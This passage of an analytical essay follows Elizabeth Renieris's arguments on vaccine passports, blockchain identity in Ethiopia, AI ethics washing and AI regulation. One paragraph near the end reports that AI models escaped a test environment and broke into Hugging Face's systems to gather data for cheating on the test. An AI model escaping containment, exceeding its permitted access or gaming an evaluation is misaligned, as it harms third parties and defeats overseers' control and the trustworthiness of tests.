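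Renieris resigned that month from the technical advisory committee of ID2020, an alliance that promotes digital identity for people who lack official documents. Ledger Insights' *Advisor resigns from ID2020 objecting to blockchain immunity passports for COVID-19* names Microsoft and Accenture among the alliance's founders. In her resignation email, reported by CoinDesk, she cited the organisation's lack of openness, corporate influence and "techno-solutionism", the habit of treating social problems as technical ones. She also said a draft ID2020 paper had presented blockchain projects as possible privacy solutions, and that the section disappeared after she queried it. She told CoinDesk (2020) that she could see only a wish to promote decentralised identity "at all costs".

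ID2020 replied that it shared Renieris's commitment to human rights. Its director, Dakota Gruener, agreed that immunity certificates without safeguards would do more harm than good, but wanted to build those safeguards into the design. Ledger Insights objected that governments might adopt certificates anyway and choose a worse system. This is a reasonable case for working on better designs, but it doesn't address Renieris's argument that governments should first establish whether certificates are justified at all.

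### Vaccine passports under both tests

By 2021 working vaccines had removed much of the scientific objection. A data test of a vaccine passport would assess whether the credential is hard to forge, reveals only what the checker needs and leaves no central record of where its owner has been. The EU certificate did fairly well on these criteria. Its QR code contained a name, date of birth and basic medical details, and a venue's app could verify the signature without contacting the issuer.

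A rights test would begin with the places that people without a certificate could no longer enter. Ada Lovelace Institute's *Checkpoints for vaccine passports* describes vaccine passports as infrastructure for segregating people and scoring the risk they pose as individuals. Officials would have to decide whether the aim was to keep infectious people out of a room or to persuade more people to get vaccinated, and compare passports with less intrusive measures, such as testing. Privacy International thought a global digital system went beyond what was necessary and proportionate, and favoured paper certificates.

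Whether a vaccine passport discriminates depends partly on who can get a vaccine. According to the podcast notes for Tech Won't Save Us, parts of the Global South might not receive mass vaccination until 2024, so a travel rule that looked neutral could exclude most people from poor countries. A study summarised by the COVID-19 Immunity Task Force, a Canadian research body, argued instead that passports were meant to protect people who were unvaccinated or could not be vaccinated, and not to exclude anyone on the basis of stereotypes. That aim is only a partial answer, because discrimination law in many countries also covers unjustified unequal effects. But the study does identify a problem for Renieris's approach, because the full range of human rights includes the right to health, which can be used to argue for a passport. If the realistic alternative is closing every restaurant, a passport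 may restrict people less.

Spain's Supreme Court reached different results with the same test. In August 2021 it refused to let Andalusia require certificates at nightclubs throughout the region, because the government had not shown that such a broad measure was necessary. A month later it approved a rule in Galicia that depended on local infection levels. The judges could use human rights law to distinguish the two schemes, but a government could not use it to predict exactly which measures they would allow.

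Renieris's most distinctive concern was what would remain after the emergency. In her April 2021 essay *What's Really at Stake with Vaccine Passports*, she called passports one example of how the pandemic was "accelerating the rollout of digital identity infrastructure". According to her description, which the policy library APO reproduces, the systems combine health information, a way to verify identity and usually a digital wallet. She thought people were paying too little attention to the identity component, especially since commercial interests were driving much of the work.

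Steve Wilson, an analyst at Constellation Research, largely agreed with her but drew a different conclusion. He argued that a vaccination certificate should prove that someone has received a vaccine and do nothing else. Like a boarding pass, it would have one well-understood meaning and be hard to reuse for other purposes. He thought developers who kept to this limit could digitise vaccination records without creating a new identity system.

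Europe's experience supports both of them to some extent. The EU regulation on COVID certificates expired in June 2023, and the certificate did not become a general identity card. But that month the World Health Organization adopted the technology as the basis for a permanent global network for verifying health documents. Events in China were a much clearer warning. Renieris and her co-authors had noted in 2020 that people there needed a green health code to use public transport or enter workplaces, and could hardly challenge the result. In June 2022, officials in Zhengzhou turned the codes of more than 1,300 bank customers red, preventing many from protesting over frozen deposits. Encrypting the health records would not have protected those customers' freedom of assembly.

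### Self-sovereign identity and the Ethiopian project

Renieris had already turned against self-sovereign identity, the broader idea behind many of these credentials. For example, a university might sign a digital degree certificate and give it to the graduate, who stores it on a phone. An employer can check the signature without contacting the university. Supporters say this gives people control because they decide when to show the credential.

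In December 2019 Renieris warned that a blockchain-based identity layer for the web "would identify us everywhere". Easy identification can encourage websites and shops to demand it where they previously accepted anonymous visitors, and a person who must show a credential to get a job has little real control over it. That month she proposed an alternative, contextual identity, which draws on Helen Nissenbaum's theory that privacy depends on whether information flows in ways that suit its setting. By March 2020 she was arguing that people really needed full data portability, the ability to move their data between services. This is itself a right about data, and the GDPR already provides a limited version of it.

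Her main case study was a digital identity project in Ethiopia. On 27 April 2021, IOHK's *Blockchain finally comes of age with the world’s biggest blockchain deployment* (2021) announced an agreement with the government to provide digital identities and school records for 5 million students and 750,000 teachers. IOHK was developing Cardano, a blockchain with its own cryptocurrency. The company promised that employers could verify grades, fraud would fall and officials could direct resources to struggling schools. But the system would also record children's behaviour and attendance from kindergarten onwards, and use machine learning on their records to personalise teaching.

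Renieris (2021), in *Why a Little-Known Blockchain-Based Identity Project in Ethiopia Should Concern Us All*, objected that offshore organisations were building the identity system during a civil war, with almost no outside scrutiny. Cardano's founder, Charles Hoskinson, had said that information attached to the students' identities would "follow them into the economic world". People who owned the cryptocurrency could vote on changes to the network, but Ethiopians had no say unless they owned some. She also argued that if the network failed, every identity that depended on it would stop working.

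The project had independent support from Salami, who argued in *Ethiopia's blockchain deal is a watershed moment* that digital identity was a first step towards financial inclusion and that most African countries lacked it. Ethiopia's education minister said the aim was to improve the quality of education, according to CoinDesk's *Cardano in Africa*. These benefits are serious, and a rights analysis would have to count them, since education is itself a human right. But an employer can check a school certificate without seeing years of reports on a child's behaviour. A proportionality test could have separated the useful certificate checks from the behaviour reports, which were the hardest part of the project to justify.

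The national system was never delivered. The developer, by then called Input Output, explained in *Delivering change in Ethiopia* that its April 2021 contract covered a pilot with 10,000 students, and that the 5 million announced belonged to a possible second phase. The pilot became available a year late. By June 2023 it had registered 38,000 pupils, nearly four times its target but less than 1 per cent of the 5 million. The company blamed civil war and changes in government for the delays, and said it had paid for the work itself. Bitcoinist later reported, based on staff messages, that the company had laid off most of the team behind the software. Hoskinson replied that the technology continued as the open-source project Hyperledger Identus.

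The outcome shows that Renieris was right to distrust the publicity, but the pilot was too small to test her predictions of harm. Her concerns apply more directly to Fayda, the government's separate biometric identity system, which had enrolled more than 10 million people by 2025. In *Digitalizing Identity*, Wodajo pointed out that leaving ethnicity out of the database would not prevent ethnic profiling, because officials could often infer a person's ethnicity from their name and address. Ethiopia had no data protection law when Wodajo wrote, during Fayda's trial phase, and Wodajo wanted one, along with independent oversight and access to the courts. In a country with weak institutions, people may need specific data rules to make their broader rights enforceable.

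### Su's objections and Renieris's answers

Su's complaint about practical detail is fair. The immunity passport article is more useful to a policymaker than a general call to apply thirty rights, because it applies a legal test to one technology and compares that technology with simpler alternatives. Renieris's layered model explains where detailed rules should go, but not what most of them should contain. It also gives little guidance on what to do when rights conflict, as they did throughout the pandemic.

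Su's objection that rights traditionally restrain states is harder to answer when a company is responsible than in the cases above, which usually involved governments. A citizen can challenge a government that requires a vaccine passport, but if a dominant app store makes an identity wallet practically unavoidable, the citizen may first have to persuade the state to regulate the company. Renieris wants regulators to hold technology companies to the same laws as everyone else, which is a workable answer where those laws are strong.

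Su (2022), in *The Promise and Perils of International Human Rights Law for AI Governance*, argues that human rights law can give authoritative meanings to disputed words such as "fairness", make it harder for companies to exploit differences between countries' rules, and provide a basis for legal accountability. But Su doubts that a framework centred on individual autonomy can settle who should own and control technology companies. Su also warns that enforcement is weak, that rights may leave economic inequality largely untouched, and that companies may turn human rights into measurements they use to regulate themselves. Renieris says something very similar happened to privacy, and she has no obvious reason to think human rights would avoid it.

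Renieris's answer on market power comes from outside human rights law. When Information Age asked what she would do first to regulate AI as "Emperor of the World", she said she would enforce existing competition law. She was especially concerned that large companies let startups develop technology with little scrutiny and then absorb it. Competition authorities can block mergers and sometimes break up companies, which individual rights claims rarely achieve. Competition law is a sensible addition to her programme, but relying on it means accepting much of Su's point.

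Renieris also admits that governments are less willing to cooperate than they were when they created many of the human rights instruments after the world wars. Her preference for reinterpreting existing rights partly avoids this problem, since a national court can apply an old right to a new technology without waiting for a new treaty. This approach offers much less to people whose courts are not independent or whose governments are using the technology against them.

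## AI: voluntary ethics, existing law and new law

Courts and legislatures act slowly, and in the late 2010s many technology companies offered voluntary AI ethics principles as a faster alternative. Renieris has said fairly little about ethics washing, the charge that organisations use such commitments to look responsible and avoid regulation. Her clearest comments on ethics come from a June 2021 podcast, MIT Sloan Management Review's *Starting Now On Technology Ethics*. She defended ethics as a way to make companies think about harm before a law forces them to, but added that "education is not a substitute for regulation".

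The laws she had in mind would require companies to follow certain procedures, such as auditing their algorithms and publishing the results. She argued that companies have no incentive to do this otherwise, but that most would probably comply if the law required it. In July 2023, New York City began requiring employers that use automated hiring tools to get a yearly bias audit and publish a summary. Researchers led by Lucas Wright checked 391 employers and found audit reports from only 18. Employers largely decide whether the law covers their tools, so the missing reports don't prove that the others broke it. Still, her prediction was too optimistic for a rule that leaves companies so much discretion.

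### The charge of ethics washing

Amnesty International made the charge in 2019, a year after it and Access Now launched the Toronto Declaration, which applies existing human rights standards to machine learning. Some company representatives had helped draft the declaration but would not endorse it in public. Company staff told Amnesty that "it would be used against them to hold them accountable". Amnesty's main example was Google, which had promised in its AI principles to be accountable to people. The principles did not stop Google from working on Dragonfly, a censored search engine for China. Amnesty thought that protests by employees and human rights groups had done more to deter the project than the principles had.

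Yeung, Howes and Pogrebna (2019), in *AI Governance by Human Rights-Centred Design, Deliberation and Oversight*, call AI ethics an "empty vessel" that anyone can fill with their preferred content. For example, two lenders might both promise fairness, but one means approving men and women at the same rate and the other means applying the same credit threshold to everyone. Companies also choose the principles that are supposed to restrain them, and people harmed when a company breaks those principles usually have no legal remedy.

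Public bodies can be selective too. The technology policy scholar Ben Wagner points out that a European advisory group's 2018 principles for AI included sustainability but left out freedom of assembly. He worries that such lists turn fundamental rights into optional ethical goals. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Principles are no guarantee of ethical AI, says Oxford ethicist*, Brent Mittelstadt doubts that principles will work as well for AI as they have in medicine, partly because developers and users don't share the same aims.

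The best defence of ethics is that it can guide people where the law sets no rule. Access Now quotes a European Commission expert group, which argued that a company that respects every legally enforceable right must still decide what it should do with a technology. For instance, a company may be free to sell a companion chatbot to lonely adults, but its designers must still decide whether the chatbot should encourage them to keep talking all night. The United Nations University adds that people need moral reasoning when human rights conflict. Yeung and colleagues reply that courts already have a structured way to resolve such conflicts. But judges also make moral judgements when they weigh a benefit against a harm, so the two positions are closer than they seem. Amnesty accepts that ethical guidelines are useful when they demand more than the law does, but it objects to companies that offer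 them as a reason not to have binding rules.

### The Notre Dame-IBM lab

Renieris has worked in the kind of industry-funded ethics programme that these critics distrust. Notre Dame and IBM launched their technology ethics lab in June 2020, seven months before the university announced her as its founding director. According to the Notre Dame Technology Ethics Center's *Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab*, IBM committed $20 million over ten years.

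She told MIT Sloan Management Review that the Notre Dame-IBM Tech Ethics Lab would ask the public for project proposals and produce practical things such as open-source toolkits, model audits and model legislation. It is unclear how many of these the lab finished under her. She also hosted its podcast on how religious and secular traditions might inform technology ethics. In the lab's *Tech on Earth Episode Transcripts*, she discusses virtue ethics with the philosopher Shannon Vallor and Islamic ethics with Amana Raquib, and complains, as she had about data governance, that debates about technology ethics are too individualistic.

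She had probably left the lab by September 2022. Her biography in *To Be a Responsible AI Leader, Focus on Being Responsible*, a report she published that month with David Kiron and Steven Mills, lists her Oxford post and several former fellowships but not the lab.

The Los Angeles Review of Books describes a more specific accusation, that industry funds academic work on "ethical AI" to promote self-regulation and head off enforceable restrictions. The lab gave critics some reason for suspicion because, according to its own history, its founders thought new technologies risked losing public trust and that industry had to prove it could be responsible. But the lab also drafts model legislation, which is an attempt to produce binding rules.

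Wagner told a Canadian parliamentary committee that serious ethics work needs outside participation, outside oversight and transparent decisions (openparliament.ca). The lab partly met the first requirement because it was housed in a university and invited public proposals. But the arrangement gave outsiders no power over IBM's products, and only a law or a binding promise by IBM could have changed that.

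### What the responsible AI surveys show

Renieris's longer collaboration is with MIT Sloan Management Review and Boston Consulting Group (BCG), a management consultancy. Their series on responsible AI, the business term for company policies and processes meant to prevent harm from AI, began in 2022. It combines global surveys of managers with a panel of invited experts, who say how much they agree with a statement and why. As guest editor, she has written up many of the results with Kiron, an editor at the review, and Mills, BCG's chief AI ethics officer.

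In the series' first year, Kiron, Renieris and Mills reported in *Why Top Management Should Focus on Responsible AI* (2022) that 18 of 21 panellists thought responsible AI belonged on top management's agenda. Kiron and colleagues also found that nearly a quarter of the more than 1,000 managers surveyed that year said their organisation had experienced an AI failure, which could mean anything from a technical lapse to a danger to the public.

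Renieris, Kiron and Mills (2023), in *Building Robust RAI Programs as Third-Party AI Tools Proliferate*, warned that many company programmes covered only AI built in-house, while employees were starting to use outside tools such as ChatGPT, sometimes without their managers' knowledge. According to BCG (2023), the 1,240 survey respondents came from organisations with annual revenues of at least $100 million, and outside tools accounted for 55 per cent of all AI failures. That figure doesn't mean that outside tools are less reliable, because more than half of the organisations used only outside tools. These tools would account for a large share of failures even if they failed no more often than in-house ones.

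Another result is more relevant to her legal argument. About half the organisations said that general laws, not written for AI, applied to their use of it. Of these, 32 per cent had detected AI failures, compared with 38 per cent of the others. Existing law may have made the first group more careful, but many of its members were banks, insurers and hospitals, which may have been more careful anyway. The difference could also arise because one group looked harder for failures.

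The panels are weaker evidence than the surveys. In 2026 nearly 80 per cent of panellists agreed that responsible AI should cover effects on the workforce, according to Data Privacy Brasil's *Responsible AI and Workforce Impact* (2026). The panellists were a small group chosen for their interest in the subject, so the figure is not evidence of what most experts or workers think, whether company programmes reduce harm, or what Renieris herself thinks. Her view is clearer in the 2023 press release, where she speaks of an "urgent need" for organisations to invest in these programmes and expand them.

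That advice suits BCG, since part of Mills's job is to help clients build such programmes. The firm also argues in a piece for European chief executives that poorly designed AI rules will hinder progress if companies stay silent. Renieris is not responsible for BCG's views on regulation, and it is consistent to want both strict laws and careful companies. But the series' latest survey shows why the critics worry. BCG reports that 85 per cent of respondents in 2025 were putting responsible AI into practice, but only 25 per cent had fully mature programmes. When asked who mainly held their organisation accountable for its use of AI, 87 per cent named people or bodies inside it and 7.5 per cent named outside regulators.

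### How far existing law reaches

When ChatGPT made AI a political issue in 2023, Renieris argued that governments should start with the laws they already had. In Marketplace's *The complications of regulating AI* (2023), she broke the technology down into "people, companies and data", all of which the law already regulates. A few months later she told Information Age that existing law could cover 90 per cent or more of AI uses.

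Two good examples support her view. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger its chatbot had misinformed about refunds. The airline suggested that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, but the tribunal applied the ordinary law of negligent misrepresentation. In the United States, the Federal Trade Commission used its general power over unfair business practices against Rite Aid, a pharmacy chain whose facial recognition system had wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters. In December 2023 the company agreed to a five-year ban on using the technology for surveillance.

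Her 90 per cent is a rough guess at the share of uses, though, and doesn't reflect how much damage each can do. The remaining 10 per cent might include the most dangerous ones. A law can also cover a practice without doing much to prevent it. Using a cloned voice to steal money is already fraud, but the police still have to find the caller. Renieris partly accepts this when she says regulators' main problem is a lack of resources. She fears a new agency would take money from regulators who already have the relevant experience.

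*Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025) describes the opposing view, that generative AI creates distinct risks that existing regulators are poorly equipped to handle. Policy Options, a Canadian public policy magazine, published a more practical objection, that existing law often acts only after the harm is done, when it may be impossible to restore a victim of algorithmic discrimination to their previous position.

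Renieris had already conceded part of this to Marketplace. She called general-purpose AI a real difficulty, because a developer who doesn't know whether a model will be used in a medical chatbot or a learning tool cannot fully assess its dangers. To limit mass misinformation, she favoured rules that apply before a system's release. She also suggested reconsidering limits on research, since companies can describe their work as research until they start selling it. Her position in 2023 was therefore less hostile to new law than one would infer from the 90 per cent figure.

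### The argument about a global regulator

In May 2023 OpenAI's leaders proposed an international body to oversee the most powerful AI, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. Renieris replied that governments had been cooperating on AI for about a decade, including through the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. She saw the proposal as a way to "kick the regulation can down the road", and compared it with John Perry Barlow's 1996 declaration that governments had no authority over cyberspace. In her view, companies could safely support a global regulator because rivalry between states made one unlikely.

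Her suspicion had some basis. In June 2023 TIME reported that OpenAI had lobbied European officials to weaken parts of the draft AI Act while its chief executive was publicly calling for global regulation. But this doesn't make the proposal a bad one. The atomic energy agency works alongside national nuclear regulators. A government could likewise enforce its consumer law while negotiating a treaty on dangerous AI, so delay is a risk only if politicians treat the negotiations as a reason to wait.

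### Present harms, future risks and jobs

In 2023, Renieris rated her worry about malicious uses of AI as ten on a scale of one to ten. She was thinking of sexual deepfakes, voice-cloning scams and discrimination, which she said concerned her more than speculation about the future. *Who Is AI Risk For?* (Domino and Weedon, 2026) makes a similar argument about the warnings of catastrophe that leading AI companies issued in September 2026. Domino and Weedon believe that treating risk as a property of a model gives too much authority to the engineers at the company that developed it and distracts from people's rights and remedies.

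One of Domino and Weedon's examples makes present and future harms harder to separate. In the summer of 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to collect data for cheating on the test. People who worry about loss of control had long warned of such behaviour, and now it had affected a real company. Domino and Weedon stress that human decisions about the test's design contributed to the breach, which fits Renieris's focus on people and companies. Hugging Face might be able to sue for negligence, but criminal hacking laws generally require intent, and prosecutors may struggle to apply them when nobody told an AI agent to break in.

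In mid-2023 Renieris was "not entirely convinced" that AI would replace white-collar jobs, and expected it to transform them, as personal computers and mobile phones had done. By late 2026 AI agents could often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. Personal computers never did that, so her comparison is much less reassuring than it was. Still, being able to do many of a job's tasks is different from replacing the worker, and she may yet be right about some occupations. Bruno Bioni, a member of the 2026 panel, also warns against looking only at job losses, noting that algorithms on delivery and ride-hailing platforms already set pay, allocate shifts and rank workers.

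### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, partly addresses the concern Renieris had raised about general-purpose AI. The Act bans a few practices, sets strict requirements for "high-risk" uses such as hiring, and has separate rules for developers of general-purpose models. The bans took effect in February 2025 and the rules for general-purpose models in August 2025.

By the time the EU AI Act was final, Renieris was writing about how to comply with it. In June 2024, Renieris, Mills and Kiron (2024) asked their panel whether organisations would be ready as the requirements took effect over the following year. *Organizations Face Challenges in Timely Compliance With the EU AI Act* reports that 47 per cent of panellists disagreed that organisations would be ready, 20 per cent agreed and the rest were neutral. Renieris and her co-authors advised organisations to set a realistic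 pace, train technical staff in the law and build better testing. They presented regulation as something that could also improve a company's products, which is a very different view from treating new law as a distraction.

The panel's doubts were reasonable. Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to apply from August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them, partly because the technical standards that companies needed were late. Under the proposal, the rules could start as late as December 2027 for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. This supports Renieris's warning that new laws take years to have any effect. Meanwhile, a rejected job applicant would still depend on older laws against discrimination.

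Other lawyers object to the Act because it protects human rights too weakly. *The European Union's AI Act*, a chapter published by Cambridge, criticises lawmakers for leaving important regulatory tasks to AI providers without adequate oversight or effective means of redress. *The Pitfalls of the European Union's Risk-Based Approach to Digital Rulemaking* makes a related argument and contrasts the Act with the GDPR, which it treats as a rights-based law. This contrast is awkward for Renieris because it makes the GDPR, which she criticises, the better model.

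### Britain's committee and the UN resolution

The most direct challenge to Renieris's preference for existing law came from people who share her concern for human rights. In July 2025 the UK Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights began investigating whether existing law protected people well enough from AI. It received more than 70 written submissions and held ten hearings. Its special adviser was Karen Yeung, the legal scholar who criticised empty ethics codes in 2019.

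In *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026, the Joint Committee on Human Rights agreed that many laws may already apply to AI, but called the overall position "patchy and confused". Several regulators deal with parts of the problem and none coordinates the work, so some victims cannot get redress. The committee called for an AI bill, a new regulator, bans on the most dangerous uses and strong penalties.

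It also objected that powerful developers can pass legal liability to the organisations that use their systems, which are often less able to find or prevent faults. If a small employer buys a biased hiring tool, existing discrimination law may let a rejected applicant sue the employer but not the developer. This is the general-purpose problem that Renieris described in 2023, and more money for existing regulators would not solve it. She fairly points out that a new agency could take experienced staff from older ones, but Parliament could give it a mainly coordinating role and leave the oversight of hospitals, banks and employers to the regulators that know them.

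A parliamentary committee can only recommend legislation. In December 2026, Business Quarter reported that Prime Minister Andy Burnham had indicated that international principles should come before a dedicated British bill. Renieris had warned three years earlier that global plans could delay action at home, although she hoped for enforcement of existing laws, while the committee wanted a new law.

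The UN Human Rights Council's resolution 63/15, of October 2026, is closer to Renieris's idea of applying the full range of human rights. The council had passed four earlier resolutions on new digital technologies, but this was its first detailed one devoted to AI alone. Yuval Shany, writing for the Institute for Ethics in AI, explains that it covers privacy, free expression, discrimination, working conditions, participation in public affairs and cultural diversity. The council reaffirmed that international law applies to AI and called on states to consider human rights when they write their own AI rules. It also encouraged governments and companies to assess how their systems might affect people's rights.

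Shany welcomes the resolution but thinks it falls short in several ways. Like other council resolutions, it is not binding, though a lawyer could cite it when asking a court to read an older right more broadly.
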